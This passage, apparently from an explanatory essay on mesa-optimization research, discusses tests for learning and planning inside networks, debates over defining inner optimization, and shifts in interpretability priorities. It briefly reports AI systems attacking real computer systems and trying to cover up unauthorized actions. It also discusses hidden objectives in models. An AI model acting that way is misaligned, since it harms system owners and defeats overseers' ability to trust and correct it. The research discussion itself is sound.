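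Tests of learning also need to separate the effects of experience from those of thinking time. The Sokoban network does much worse without its stored plans, but it can form those plans without any new information, so a drop in performance after a system's state is erased isn't enough to show learning. A researcher could instead erase the state of two copies, one that has seen new evidence and one that has run for the same number of steps without any. If performance drops equally in both, the test has found no sign of learning from experience.

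Tests of internal representations need cases where the representation should be absent. Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text, where a model has no rhyme to prepare for. When predicting tokens eight positions ahead, these probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency. In couplets, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme far better, although it was also about eight tokens away on average. This ruled out the possibility that models always encode distant words.

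### Whether a definition has to come first

Some people doubt that safety research needs a definition of inner optimization, because most of the argument for worrying about wrong goals holds whether or not the model uses search.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* calls it "not meaningful" to ask whether transformers truly do mesa-optimization. Read literally, the 2019 definition might include some forms of linear regression. It might also include an attention layer, because the layer scans many inputs and gives some more weight. The post says it is more important to ask whether a model can make long-term plans that would be catastrophic if it carried them out. Its most extreme example is an AI that simulates large parts of the world and picks the plan with the best simulated result.

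One commenter was less interested in how much mesa-optimization happens than in what cognitive work a model does, how, and towards what ends. One of the post's authors agreed. This approach has already produced good research. The account of how routes grow and fade in the Sokoban network would be just as informative if everyone agreed the network was not an inner optimizer. Olsson and colleagues learned a lot about induction heads using a score that covers almost any use of context.

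However, "long-term planning" is no easier to define than "search". An agent that schedules a payment for next year affects the distant future, but may do so in one simple step. Treating planning as a matter of degree doesn't remove the problem, because the measures above would rank some systems in different orders.

How precise a definition needs to be depends on the claim. Researchers can start exploring a network without a definition and describe whatever they find. But if they report that a model doesn't plan, or plans less than its predecessor, they have to say what they would have counted as planning. Otherwise, a developer could choose the measure that makes the model look safest.

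### Definitions that depend on the mechanism

The 2019 definition is about what happens inside a model, so researchers can check whether a model meets it only as far as they understand the model's workings. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on understanding models fully, by breaking networks into components and explaining how these work together. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months and toward describing what models do at other levels of abstraction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

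Part of the reason is that developers have urgent questions about particular incidents. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions. They may be able to find out without fully explaining the model or deciding whether it is an inner optimizer.

Some researchers are more hopeful about reading networks in detail. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire examined 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he concluded that about 70% of them had one main meaning. In 2023, he had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that a complete picture would still be hard to guarantee, because a neuron with an innocent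 meaning could have a different role in combination with others.

Nanda's objection matters more for claims that a model doesn't meet the 2019 definition than for claims that it does. An incomplete account of a model can show that it contains a search if researchers understand the parts that carry out the search, as they largely do in the Sokoban network. To show that a model contains no search, or no hidden objective, they would have to rule it out everywhere, including in combinations of parts that look harmless separately.
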